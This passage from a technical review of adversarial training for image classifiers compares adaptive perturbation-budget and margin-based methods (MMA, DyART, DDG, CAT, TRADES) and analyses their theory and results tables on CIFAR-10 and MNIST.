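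A higher α widens the spread of budgets, but it also raises the average budget whenever the network classifies most training images correctly. Fakorede and colleagues don't compare their rules with a larger uniform budget in the last 30 epochs, so the higher average could account for much of the gain. Only the gap rule sets budgets below 8/255, yet the two rules have nearly identical AutoAttack results, which suggests that larger budgets for easy images matter more than smaller ones for hard images.

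### Which images should get the larger budgets?

Apart from the spread rule, all of these schemes perturb vulnerable images less than robust ones. Balaji and colleagues defend this by arguing that some images lie too close to another class for a full budget to be feasible. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two linearly separable classes, each at a distance of 1.75 from the best boundary. Training with a budget of 1 produced nearly the right boundary, but a budget of 4 distorted it, because no linear classifier can keep every point that far away.

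Fakorede and colleagues focus instead on easy images, which often have a low loss even after an attack at 8/255 and so contribute little to training unless PGD can move them further. They support this with a theorem that the same budget raises the loss more for images that start with a higher loss. The proof treats the loss as linear around each image and assumes that a higher loss means a larger input gradient. But the length of that gradient is 1 − p_y times the slope of the soft logit margin in input space, and this slope can differ widely between images. The theorem therefore describes a plausible tendency, but the loss of some vulnerable images may rise less than that of easier ones.

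One argument for attacking vulnerable images more strongly is that their margins most need to grow. Once a scheme lowers an image's budget to its current margin, training no longer requires robustness much beyond that margin. Some reweighting methods give vulnerable images more weight in the loss for this reason. Small margins also matter most in Cheng and colleagues' own theory. For networks with no training errors, they bound the test error by a quantity that grows with the average of 1/m, where m combines the smallest changes to the input and to the output probabilities that cause an error. An image with m = 0.1 contributes a term of 10 to this average, and one with m = 2 contributes a term of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues respond that a large uniform budget stops the network from fitting these vulnerable images, so a smaller one may leave them with larger margins. Whether it does depends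 on whether the network could have learned to resist the larger attack.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the direction more directly. They used single-step training, which replaces PGD with one gradient step and takes much less computation. It can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist the single-step attack but suddenly loses robustness to stronger ones.

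They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and sorted each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence in the true class. In one experiment, they divided each batch into four groups and raised the budget of one group from 8/255 to 16/255. Training remained stable when they raised it for the images with the highest confidence, but was more prone to catastrophic overfitting when they raised it for those with the lowest confidence, most of which were misclassified.

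Another experiment used 32 groups of four images each. Lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 percentage points, accuracy under 10-step PGD by 0.47, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss by 0.41. Raising the budget of confident groups to 12/255 slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

These results support using smaller budgets for vulnerable images, at least in single-step training. The gains in robustness are small, though, and the benefit may be smaller in multi-step PGD training because it is less prone to catastrophic overfitting.

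### Confidence ranks in single-step training

Zhao and colleagues turned these findings into a method called distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG). It sets an image's budget from its confidence rank r in the batch:

ε_r = 8/255 + (2/255) × [tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

The tanh function changes from −1 to 1 over a few ranks, so most of the batch keeps a budget of 8/255. About eight images at one end of the ranking get roughly 4/255, and about eight at the other end get roughly 12/255. The paper states that r counts up from the most confident image, but it must count up from the least confident for confident images to get the larger budgets, as intended. DDG needs the network's predictions to rank the images, but it runs no extra attacks and stores no budgets.

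DDG also changes the labels. When the attack succeeds, the label puts more weight on the true class and less on the most likely wrong class. A third component penalises differences between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step.

Zhao and colleagues removed each component in turn. The table gives the results at each network's best checkpoint, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Version | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss |
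|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDG | 82.67% | 60.44% | 49.86% |
| Without individual budgets | 81.70% | 59.54% | 49.58% |
| Without label changes | 80.38% | 58.21% | 50.87% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 84.32% | 58.71% | 49.08% |

Individual budgets raised clean accuracy by about one point and accuracy under PGD by 0.9 points. In a second set of results, which for DDG match its final checkpoint, the clean gain remained but the PGD gain disappeared (59.70% with individual budgets and 59.79% without). The label changes had a larger effect under PGD but lowered accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss by a point. As with CAT, changing the labels seems to help more against attacks based on cross-entropy than against those based on the logit margin.

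Under AutoAttack, DDG had almost no overall gain over TDAT, the earlier single-step method whose framework the group experiments used. DDG scored 60.44% and TDAT 56.36% under 10-step PGD, but the same checkpoints scored 48.08% and 48.06% under AutoAttack. DDG was 0.8 points ahead at the final checkpoint, mainly because TDAT lost accuracy late in training.

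## What happens to examples with small margins

Using smaller budgets for vulnerable images makes sense if the full budget does little to help them. Ding and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this. When the budget exceeds an image's margin, fixed-budget adversarial training can lower the image's loss and still move the decision boundary closer to it.

### Budgets above and below the margin

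Their Theorem 3.1 covers one image and one weight update. Let L be the logit margin with its sign reversed, so L is negative where the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. Let ρ be the highest value of L within the budget ε before the update, and let D be the distance from the image to the nearest point where L is at least ρ. The update can change D, but ρ stays fixed. If the update lowers the highest loss within ε, then D doesn't shrink. What this means for the margin d depends on the budget:

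- If ε equals d, then ρ is zero and D is the margin itself, so the margin doesn't shrink.
- If ε is smaller than d, then ρ is at most zero and D is a lower bound on the margin, both before and after the update.
- If ε is larger than d, then ρ is at least zero and D is an upper bound on the margin.

Before the update, the worst point within the budget has a loss L of ρ, so D is at most ε. After the update, every point within the budget has an L below ρ, so D is larger than ε. The bounds depend on the sign of ρ. If ρ is zero or less, every misclassified point has an L of at least ρ, because its L is at least zero, so D can't exceed the margin. If ρ is zero or more, every point with an L of at least ρ is misclassified, so D can't be smaller than the margin.

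A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a margin can shrink. Suppose the loss at distance δ from the image is δ − 1, so the margin is 1, and the training budget is 2. An update that changes the loss to 5(δ − 0.8)/12 reduces the loss at distance 2 from 1 to 0.5, but it also reduces the margin from 1 to 0.8.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the image (δ = 0) | −1 | −0.33 |
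| Loss at the old boundary (δ = 1) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Loss at the budget (δ = 2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance at which the loss reaches 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Margin | 1 | 0.8 |

The update halves the loss on the attacked image and raises the upper bound from 2 to 3.2, but the margin falls by a fifth. The loss has become flatter, so it is lower far from the image and higher near it.

A margin above the budget can shrink too. With the same budget of 2, an update that changes the loss from δ − 3 to 3(δ − 2.5) lowers the loss at the budget from −1 to −1.5, but the margin falls from 3 to 2.5. The margin can't fall to 2 or below, because every point within the budget now has a negative loss. An image whose margin starts below the budget has no such lower limit, and an update that lowers its training loss may even cause the network to misclassify it.

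Theorem 3.1 uses the logit margin as the loss, whereas training normally uses cross-entropy. Ding and colleagues use an approximate argument to extend the lower-bound case to cross-entropy. The gradients of the cross-entropy and the reversed soft logit margin have the same direction, and PGD uses only the direction. Fixed-budget training therefore approximately raises a lower bound on the margin when the budget is no larger than the distance to the soft boundary.

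The theorem also assumes that the update lowers the image's loss. A real update is meant to lower the average loss of a batch, so it can raise the loss of an individual image.

### Raising the budget gradually

If large budgets cause trouble by exceeding the margins, starting with a small budget should help. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with PGDLS (PGD with linear scaling), which raises the budget from zero to its final value over the first 50 of about 140 training epochs. The table compares PGDLS with training at the full budget from the start. Robust accuracy is measured under their combined white-box and transfer attacks at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

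| Final budget | Clean, fixed | Robust, fixed | Clean, gradual | Robust, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 85.63% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 70.68% | 47.00% |
| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 58.36% | 41.13% |
| 32/255 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 38.80% | 24.96% |

At 24/255, training with the fixed budget collapses to about 10% accuracy, while the gradual schedule produces a working network. At 8/255 the schedule makes almost no difference.

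Ding and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory, but the evidence is fairly weak. They found that nearly all margins are close to zero early in training, so a fixed budget of 8/255 presumably exceeds most of them too. Training with that budget still works well, so a budget above the margin doesn't by itself stop margins from growing. The collapse at 24/255 may have a simpler cause. Under very strong attacks, an untrained network may fail to learn useful features and make the same prediction for every image, as Mądry and colleagues saw with small networks. A gradual schedule would help with this whether or not the argument about bounds is right.

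On MNIST in ℓ∞, gradually increasing the perturbation budget was also enough for training to succeed at 0.45, where fixed-budget training failed. MMA brought no further benefit, and Ding and colleagues suspect this is because the task is too easy to need a separate budget for each example.

### Margins during training

Ding and colleagues then compared how margins develop under fixed-budget training and MMA. They trained one network, PGD-2.5, with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and another, MMA-3.0, with a hinge threshold of 3. After every epoch, they used 1,000 steps of DDN to estimate the ℓ2 margins of the same 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images.

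The average margin grew in both networks, but in PGD-2.5, which was trained with a fixed budget, some margins stayed near zero throughout while others rose above 2.5. By the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 in PGD-2.5, compared with 20.4% in MMA-3.0. Ding and colleagues conclude that fixed-budget training stops enlarging the margins of hard images but keeps enlarging those of easy ones, whereas MMA aims to enlarge the margin of every image.

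The networks do differ, but most of these tiny margins probably belong to misclassified images, whose margin is zero. PGD-2.5 misclassifies 34.8% of test images and MMA-3.0 misclassifies 17.9%, close to each network's share of training images with margins below 0.05. The histograms may therefore mainly show that PGD-2.5 misclassifies about a third of its training images. The comparison also favours MMA because 2.5 was the largest budget Ding and colleagues used for fixed-budget ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10.

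### How a higher hinge threshold affects hard examples

An appendix to the same paper provides a better test of whether MMA protects hard examples. Ding and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and reported the quartiles of the distances it found, counting misclassified images as zero. A quarter of the images have distances below the lower quartile.

| Network | Clean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
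|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.4% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| MMA-3.0 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 | 1.09 |
| PGD-2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |

From MMA-1.0 to MMA-3.0, the mean margin rises from 0.85 to 1.09, but the lower quartile falls from 0.32 to 0.21 and clean accuracy falls by 7.2 percentage points. A higher hinge threshold therefore enlarges the margins of easy images but shrinks those of hard ones.

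The quartiles also suggest that with the higher threshold, fewer images lie just inside the boundary and more lie on the wrong side of it. MMA-3.0 misclassifies 18.8% of the images, and another 6.2% have positive margins below 0.21. MMA-1.0 misclassifies 11.6%, and another 13.4% have positive margins below 0.32. If the margins of those 13.4% are spread evenly over that range, nearly 9% of all images have positive margins below 0.21.

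This is unsurprising because MMA's objective gives hard images no extra weight. An image with a margin of 1.2 contributes to the boundary loss when the threshold is 3 but not when it is 1, so with the higher threshold it competes with harder images for the network's capacity. Ding and colleagues also saved the checkpoint with the largest average margin on 5,000 held-out images, which may have favoured networks that do well on easy images.

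Training with a well-chosen fixed budget works about as well as MMA on hard images. PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0 have nearly the same clean accuracy, median margin and upper quartile. PGD-1.0's lower quartile is 0.04 higher, but with 1,000 images that difference could be sampling error. MMA does much better than PGD-2.5 on hard images because a budget of 2.5 is too large for this network. PGD-2.5 has the highest mean margin in the table even though it misclassifies a third of the images.

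The results on MNIST are more favourable to MMA. Raising the hinge threshold from 2 to 6 increased the mean distance from 2.15 to 2.76, while the lower quartile stayed almost the same, at 1.81 and 1.84. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. MMA-4.0 matched PGD-2.0 in clean accuracy and lower quartile but had a higher mean distance, at 2.67 against 2.32. So MMA can increase the larger margins without reducing the small ones, at least on an easier dataset.

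### How the boundary moves

Some small margins are a by-product of learning to classify. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). After each epoch, they used DeepFool to estimate the average distance to the boundary for 1,000 images. They also measured this distance for misclassified images, whose margin is zero under Ding and colleagues' definition.

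Mickisch and colleagues found that, with ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance from images to the decision boundary peaked after the first epoch and then fell, even while test accuracy improved. When they replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the average stayed relatively high. In both cases, misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving towards them. They attribute this movement to the cross-entropy loss, which penalises errors and so pulls the boundary towards the misclassified images. Once the boundary passes such an image, the network classifies it correctly, but its margin starts near zero. The same movement can bring the boundary closer to correctly classified images on the other side. The study is preliminary and used small networks, and DeepFool, the method used to measure the distances,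 can overestimate them.

Xu and colleagues measured how fast the decision boundary moves relative to individual images during training. They define this speed as the rate at which an image's margin changes. It equals ∇θ d · θ′, where ∇θ d is the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights and θ′ is the rate at which training changes the weights. The speed is positive when the boundary is moving away from the image.

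An update that increases one image's margin can decrease another's. For example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b fixed at zero gives the image (1, 0.5) an ℓ2 margin of 1 and a second image of the same class, (−0.7, 2.4), a margin of 1.5. The margin gradients are (0.08, −0.06) for the first image and (−0.32, 0.24) for the second. They point in opposite directions, so turning the boundary away from either image turns it towards the other. An update along the sum of the two gradients increases the second margin at a rate of 0.12 and decreases the first at a rate of 0.03, so the average margin grows while the more vulnerable image's margin shrinks.

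Xu and colleagues call this conflicting dynamics. To see how common it is, they took two partly trained ResNet-18 networks and applied one update of fixed-budget adversarial training to each, using 10-step PGD at 8/255 in ℓ∞. One network, trained normally, had 85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The other, trained adversarially, had 75% clean accuracy and 42% accuracy under 20-step PGD. They replaced batch normalization with group normalization because batch normalization makes the decision boundary differ between training and testing. They found the boundary points with 100 iterations of FAB and kept only those that passed their tests for a locally closest point.

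Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the speed was negative for 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. All these images were in the batch used for the update, so training was moving the boundary towards images it was supposed to protect.

Two effects could explain this. An update might lower an image's loss at 8/255 but still shrink its margin, which is possible under Theorem 3.1 when the budget exceeds the margin. Or it might raise the image's loss while lowering the average loss of the batch. Xu and colleagues don't separate the two effects. An attack that stops at the boundary would fix only the first. In the linear example, the two gradients conflict even though both come from the closest boundary points.

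### DyART

Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART), the method that Xu and colleagues built in response, gives small margins more weight. Its loss is

average cross-entropy on unaltered images + (λ/n) · Σ h(Rᵢ)

where n is the batch size and Rᵢ is a close lower bound on image i's margin. The cost function is

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R is below r₀, and zero otherwise

The threshold r₀ works like MMA's hinge threshold. Below it, the cost falls as the margin grows, and it falls fastest for the smallest margins. An extra unit of margin reduces the cost at a rate of exp(−αR), so a small weight update lowers the total cost only if

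Σ exp(−αRᵢ) · speedᵢ > 0

An update that moves the boundary towards an image with a small margin must increase other margins by much more to compensate. In the linear example, α = 3 gives the margin of 1 about 4.5 times the weight of the margin of 1.5, which more than offsets the second image's gradient being four times as long. The update now increases the smaller margin and decreases the larger one.

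This preference is much weaker with the settings Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255 (about 0.063). If the code measures margins on the same scale, the weight falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the threshold, so an image with almost no margin counts about 1.2 times as much as one with a margin of nearly 16/255. On Tiny ImageNet, with α = 5 and r₀ = 32/255, the ratio is about 1.9. DyART's margin loss on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to MMA's linear hinge. Much of the difference between the methods may instead come from the denominator of the margin gradient, which MMA leaves out, or from how they search for boundary points.

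Brooks and colleagues found similar results. With λ = 25, adding DyART's exponential cost to the Elsayed loss with burn-in lowered accuracy under APGD-CE from 27.64% to 26.78%. Accuracy rose to 49.26% only when λ was 1,000. They conclude that penalising small margins more heavily is very beneficial, but most of the gain came with the larger λ, and almost all of it disappeared under AutoAttack.

To avoid the separate gradient that standard FAB needs for each class, Xu and colleagues replaced the decision boundary with a soft one. It consists of the points where

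f_y(x) − (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · f_j(x)) = 0, summing over all classes j other than y

The soft boundary with β = 1 is the one MMA uses. A larger β brings it closer to the decision boundary, because the ordinary logit margin on the soft boundary is at most log(K − 1)/β, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this limit is 0.44 for DyART, which uses β = 5, and 2.2 for MMA. When FAB is used to find the soft boundary, it needs one gradient per iteration, however many classes there are. The loss uses the distance to the soft boundary, Rᵢ, as a lower bound on the margin.

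A training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows:

1. The network classifies the unaltered images. The cross-entropy term includes all of them.
2. For each image on the correct side of its soft boundary, 20 iterations of FAB search for the closest soft boundary point.
3. The algorithm discards points that are too far from the boundary or whose perturbation has the wrong sign for too many pixel values. About 95% of the points pass both checks.
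4. For each remaining image with a distance below r₀, the algorithm computes the gradient of the cost h from the margin gradient at the boundary point.
5. The weights change along the combined gradient, which the algorithm shortens if it is too long.

DyART applies only the cross-entropy term to images the network misclassifies, so it starts with ten epochs of ordinary training. Step 3 omits the ℓ∞ test, which most points fail after only 20 iterations, so some of the points DyART trains on may be far from the closest boundary point.

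### The effect of one DyART update

Xu and colleagues applied one DyART update and one fixed-budget update to the same networks, using the same batch. They measured speeds relative to the exact decision boundary, so DyART got no advantage from training on the soft one. In the network from ordinary training, most margins were below 4/255. Of these images, 29.2% had a negative speed under fixed-budget training and 15.3% under DyART. In the partly robust network, DyART also reduced the share with a negative speed in each of the three groups with the smallest margins.

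The reduction is large enough that sampling error probably doesn't explain it. If the batch had 256 images, as in their full training runs, the standard error of each share would be about three percentage points. But a single update is weak evidence of how margins develop over a whole training run. An image that loses margin in one step may gain more in the next, when the batch contains different images. The share also gives the same weight to an image that barely loses any margin as to one that loses a lot. Xu and colleagues rescaled the speeds so that the largest was 1, so the reported speeds don't show how far the boundary moved.

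The formula also gives the speed for an infinitesimal step, but a real step is finite, and the closest boundary point can jump elsewhere. The shares exclude misclassified images and those for which FAB found no good boundary point. If these were unusually hard images, the measurement would miss the ones that matter most. Both starting networks came from other training methods, so we can't tell whether conflicts are still as rare after DyART has trained a network for many epochs.

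### Giving vulnerable images more weight

Other methods keep the same budget for every image but give vulnerable images more weight in the loss. Xu and colleagues describe two from 2021, GAIRAT and MAIL. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to change the prediction and gives more weight to images that need fewer. MAIL gives more weight to images with smaller logit margins. Both measures take less computation than searching for the closest adversarial example.

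The step count is a rough measure. With steps of 2/255, for example, PGD can cross the boundary on the first step for images with ℓ∞ margins of 0.2/255 and 1.8/255, giving both the same count. PGD also follows the gradient of the loss, which may not lead towards the nearest part of the boundary. Xu and colleagues cite the MAIL paper for the finding that the count is likely to give a wrong estimate of robustness.

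MAIL's measure avoids the coarse steps, but it can rank images in the wrong order when φ is steeper near some images than near others. An image with a logit margin of 4 and an average slope of 8 along the shortest path to the boundary has a margin of 0.5. Another image with a logit margin of 2 and an average slope of 2 has a margin of 1, but MAIL would treat it as more vulnerable.

Even with perfect estimates, reweighting would not remove the problem that Theorem 3.1 describes, because it changes how much an attacked image counts in the loss but not how far the attack moves the image. If the budget exceeds the margin, a higher weight makes training try harder to raise an upper bound on the margin, and the margin itself may still shrink. DyART avoids this by applying its weights at the decision boundary, provided FAB finds the right point.

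### When a small budget keeps a margin small

Adaptive-budget schemes such as IAAT and CAT have the opposite weakness. If an image's budget falls below its margin, the image may contribute too little to training for the margin to grow further. In the linear classifier, for example, the image at (1, 0.5) has an ℓ2 margin of 1. The table shows how fast this margin grows when the network trains on the image with different budgets, using the logistic loss and a learning rate of one.

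| Budget | Logit margin at the attacked point | Weight of the image (1 − p_y) | Growth of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −5 | 0.99 | 0.050 |

Doubling the budget from 1 to 2 doubles the growth, but halving it cuts the growth to less than a sixth. If other images pull the boundary the other way at a rate of 0.01, the margin still grows with a budget of 1 and shrinks with a budget of 0.5. (In a linear classifier, a budget above the margin does no harm. The earlier example of a shrinking margin requires the loss to change its slope, which a deep network can do near one image without affecting the others much.)

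A margin is therefore more likely to stall near its budget than to collapse. As the margin shrinks towards the stored budget, the attack comes closer to the boundary and the image's weight rises again. The scheme's update rule also matters. CAT always attacks a little beyond the stored budget until the budget reaches its cap, so it keeps attacking a vulnerable image near its boundary. IAAT raises a budget by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so a margin that grows faster than this will eventually exceed its budget and then grow more slowly.

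MMA provides some evidence that training on small perturbations doesn't keep margins small. It trains on perturbations as long as each image's current margin, and most of the 500 margins that Ding and colleagues tracked grew from near zero. But the lower quartile of margins fell as the hinge threshold rose, so perturbations at the boundary aren't enough to protect hard images when easier ones compete with them. In Zhao and colleagues' single-step experiments, halving the perturbation budget for the images the model was least confident about slightly raised accuracy under PGD. But that accuracy is an average over all test images, so it could have risen even if the margins of the images with halved budgets stayed small.

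### Ambiguous images and excess margin

Perhaps some margins should stay small. Suppose two images from different classes are a distance of 1 apart and the network classifies both correctly. Their margins can't add up to more than 1, because the network assigns every point within an image's margin to that image's class. If the first image has a margin of 0.7, the second can have at most 0.3. When two such images look alike, a negative boundary speed for one of them is not a defect of the training method. This could explain some of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues counted.

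Enlarging the margin of a mislabelled image makes the network worse. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network fits that label with a margin of 0.3, it classifies every image within 0.3 of the picture as a dog, including correctly labelled cats. But a mislabelled image that the network barely fits will usually be close to the boundary, so DyART, GAIRAT and MAIL would all tend to give it extra weight, and MMA would keep pushing the boundary away from it. Training on data with deliberately changed labels could show how much this affects each method.

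According to Xu and colleagues, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli raised another objection in 2022. They argued that adversarial training increases margins more than necessary along adversarial directions, and that this may be one reason robust networks lose clean accuracy. They proposed a training method that reduces the excess.

The Carlini–Wagner distances for CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. From PGD-0.5 to PGD-2.5, the upper-quartile distance rises from 1.21 to 2.10 while clean accuracy falls from 89.2% to 65.2%. MMA shows the same pattern, but milder. The large margins may not be what lowers accuracy, since a larger training budget also pushes hard images further into other classes. If they are, limiting the margins of easy images could free capacity for hard ones. That would favour a moderate hinge threshold in MMA or DyART over one that almost no image can reach.

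## The authors' measurements across perturbation sizes

A higher hinge threshold enlarges the margins of easy images and shrinks those of hard ones, so whether it helps depends on which perturbation sizes matter. Ding and colleagues recommend MMA for a defender who doesn't know how strong the attacks will be, because it is supposed to avoid the choice between a small and a large fixed budget. A network trained with a small budget loses most of its accuracy under stronger attacks, and one trained with a large budget makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

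### The CIFAR-10 test

The main test uses WideResNet-28-4, a network with 28 layers and four times the usual number of channels. Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy at eight ℓ∞ budgets, from 4/255 to 32/255 in steps of 4/255. At each budget they ran white-box PGD repeatedly from random starting points, then added transfer attacks from 32 trained models. The transfer attacks lowered MMA-32's accuracy more than that of the fixed-budget networks, so including them affects the comparison.

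The table includes two other kinds of defence. The PGD ensemble combines several networks trained with different fixed budgets. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs before and after a fixed-budget attack.

| Network | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 0.22% |
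| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 1.54% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 0.16% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 0.43% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 0.80% |
| PGD ensemble | 87.38% | 64.59% | 46.95% | 28.88% | 15.10% | 2.35% | 0.39% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 0.69% |

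The best evidence for MMA is the comparison between MMA-20 and PGD-8. MMA-20 has higher clean accuracy and is more robust at every budget except 4/255, where it trails by 0.8 points. The two are nearly equal at 8/255, and MMA-20 leads by 4.2 points at 16/255. MMA-20 is the better network unless the defender cares mainly about very small perturbations.

MMA-32 and PGD-16 are harder to compare. MMA-32 has 15.5 points more clean accuracy and is ahead at 4/255 and 8/255, but PGD-16 is ahead at every budget from 12/255 up. The comparison also includes no network trained at a fixed budget between 8/255 and 16/255, and one trained at 10/255 or 12/255 might have come closer to MMA-32.

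The PGD ensemble has about the same accuracy as MMA-32 at 4/255 and 8/255. It is 3 points better on clean images but worse at larger budgets. MMA needs only one network, whereas an ensemble requires training several and running all of them on every image. A second ensemble, made of networks whose training budgets rose gradually, reached 48.21% at 8/255, a point more than MMA-32, but only 76.73% on clean images.

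TRADES did better than MMA-32 on clean images and at every budget up to 12/255, and slightly worse at 16/255 and above. It trains with a single budget of about 8/255, so a fixed budget doesn't prevent a network from doing well over a wide range. However, the TRADES network is a WideResNet-34-10, with roughly eight times as many weights as the MMA networks, so we can't tell from this comparison which training method is better.

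### How the choice of average changes the ranking

Ding and colleagues summarise each network with two averages, one over the eight robust accuracies and one that also includes clean accuracy. The next table shows both, along with averages over the smaller budgets, calculated from the same results.

| Network | 4/255 and 8/255 | 4/255 to 16/255 | All eight budgets | All eight and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
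| PGD-8 | 57.10% | 38.29% | 20.03% | 27.27% |
| PGD-16 | 52.04% | 40.11% | 23.21% | 28.28% |
| MMA-12 | 55.69% | 36.73% | 19.15% | 26.87% |
| MMA-32 | 56.00% | 40.60% | 22.51% | 29.39% |
| PGD ensemble | 55.77% | 38.88% | 20.69% | 28.10% |
| TRADES | 61.94% | 43.79% | 23.65% | 30.46% |

TRADES scores highest in every column. Among the other five networks, PGD-8 has the highest average over the two smallest budgets, MMA-32 over the first four, and PGD-16 over all eight. MMA-32 is again the best of the five when the average includes clean accuracy.

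MMA-32 therefore beats PGD-16 in the nine-value average only because of its clean accuracy. It is 0.70 points behind on the robust average over all eight budgets and 15.50 points ahead on clean images, so it comes out ahead once clean accuracy gets more than about 4% of the total weight. In the nine-value average, clean accuracy gets 11%. Most defenders would presumably give it at least that much, since most images that a classifier receives are unaltered.

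An appendix that compares OMMA-32 with MMA-32 gives 28.36% and 29.39% as average robust accuracies, but these are the averages that include clean accuracy.

The mean margin, which MMA is designed to increase, also gives clean accuracy some weight, because it equals the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, which starts at the clean accuracy. Joining the measured points with straight lines and ignoring margins beyond 32/255 gives a mean margin of roughly 8.9/255 for MMA-32, 8.8/255 for PGD-16, 8.1/255 for PGD-8 and 9.3/255 for TRADES. By its own criterion, MMA-32 is clearly better than PGD-8 but only about level with PGD-16.

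Averaging over budgets still requires a guess about the attacker's strength, because it assumes a range of budgets and counts each one equally. Half of the eight budgets are 20/255 or more, where no network in the table classifies more than 14% of images correctly. At 32/255, the attacker can change every colour value by an eighth of its full range, four times the conventional limit. A defender who considers such attacks unlikely should give them less weight, which favours PGD-8 and TRADES over PGD-16.

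*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting accuracy as a curve across all budgets instead of at one budget. Risse and colleagues later proved that choosing several budgets isn't enough either. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. PGD-16 and MMA-32 come close to this on a real dataset, CIFAR-10, with budgets up to 8/255 in one set and budgets from 12/255 up in the other.

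Scionis and colleagues rank defences by area under the curve. They divide each network's area by that of an imaginary network whose margin on every image is the largest among the networks compared. Using the area removes the need to choose a reference budget, but they warn that it doesn't show whether a network is more robust to small or large perturbations. They advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their use. This isn't necessary when one curve lies entirely below another. In their tests, for example, a network trained against three norms at once was less robust in ℓ∞ than the top-ranked one at every perturbation size. In the CIFAR-10 results above, TRADES is more robust than PGD-8 at all eight budgets and only 0.2 points worse on clean images, so TRADES would come out ahead on almost any average.

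### Sensitivity to the hinge threshold

Ding and colleagues also claim that MMA is insensitive to its hinge threshold d_max, so users can set it high without careful tuning. Clean accuracy partly supports this, since it falls by only about 4 points, from 88.59% to 84.36%, as d_max rises from 12/255 to 32/255. By contrast, doubling the budget in fixed-budget training from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points.

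Robustness depends more on the threshold. From MMA-12 to MMA-32, accuracy rises from 11.45% to 18.91% at 16/255 but falls by 3 points at 4/255. Most of the gain at 16/255 comes from raising the threshold from 12/255 to 20/255. Raising it further to 32/255 adds only 2.4 points at 16/255 and 0.3 points at 8/255, but accounts for about two of the three points lost at 4/255.

One likely reason for the smaller gains is that few images reach the higher thresholds. Only about 8% of test images have measured margins above 20/255 in MMA-20, and fewer than 1% have margins above 32/255 in MMA-32. Margins on training images are probably larger, but if most of them also stay below 32/255, the threshold rarely stops the network from training on an image, and raising it further would change little. A high d_max therefore doesn't make training collapse, as a large fixed budget can, but a defender still has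 to decide how much accuracy under weak attacks to give up for accuracy under strong ones.

### The ℓ2 results and the DDN network

The ℓ2 experiments on CIFAR-10 compare more fixed budgets, which makes them a better test of whether MMA beats a well-chosen fixed budget. Ding and colleagues tested at budgets of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. They also tested the network that Rony and colleagues had trained with DDN. The last two columns give the average accuracy over the five budgets, first without and then with clean accuracy included.

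| Network | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Five budgets | Five and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.1% | 65.6% | 33.2% | 2.3% | 22.5% | 33.6% |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 46.1% | 11.9% | 31.0% | 39.7% |
| PGD-1.5 | 75.8% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 20.1% | 34.9% | 41.8% |
| PGD-2.5 | 65.2% | 55.6% | 45.8% | 26.0% | 36.1% | 40.9% |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.0% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 4.7% | 25.1% | 35.6% |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2% | 65.9% | 45.7% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 40.5% |
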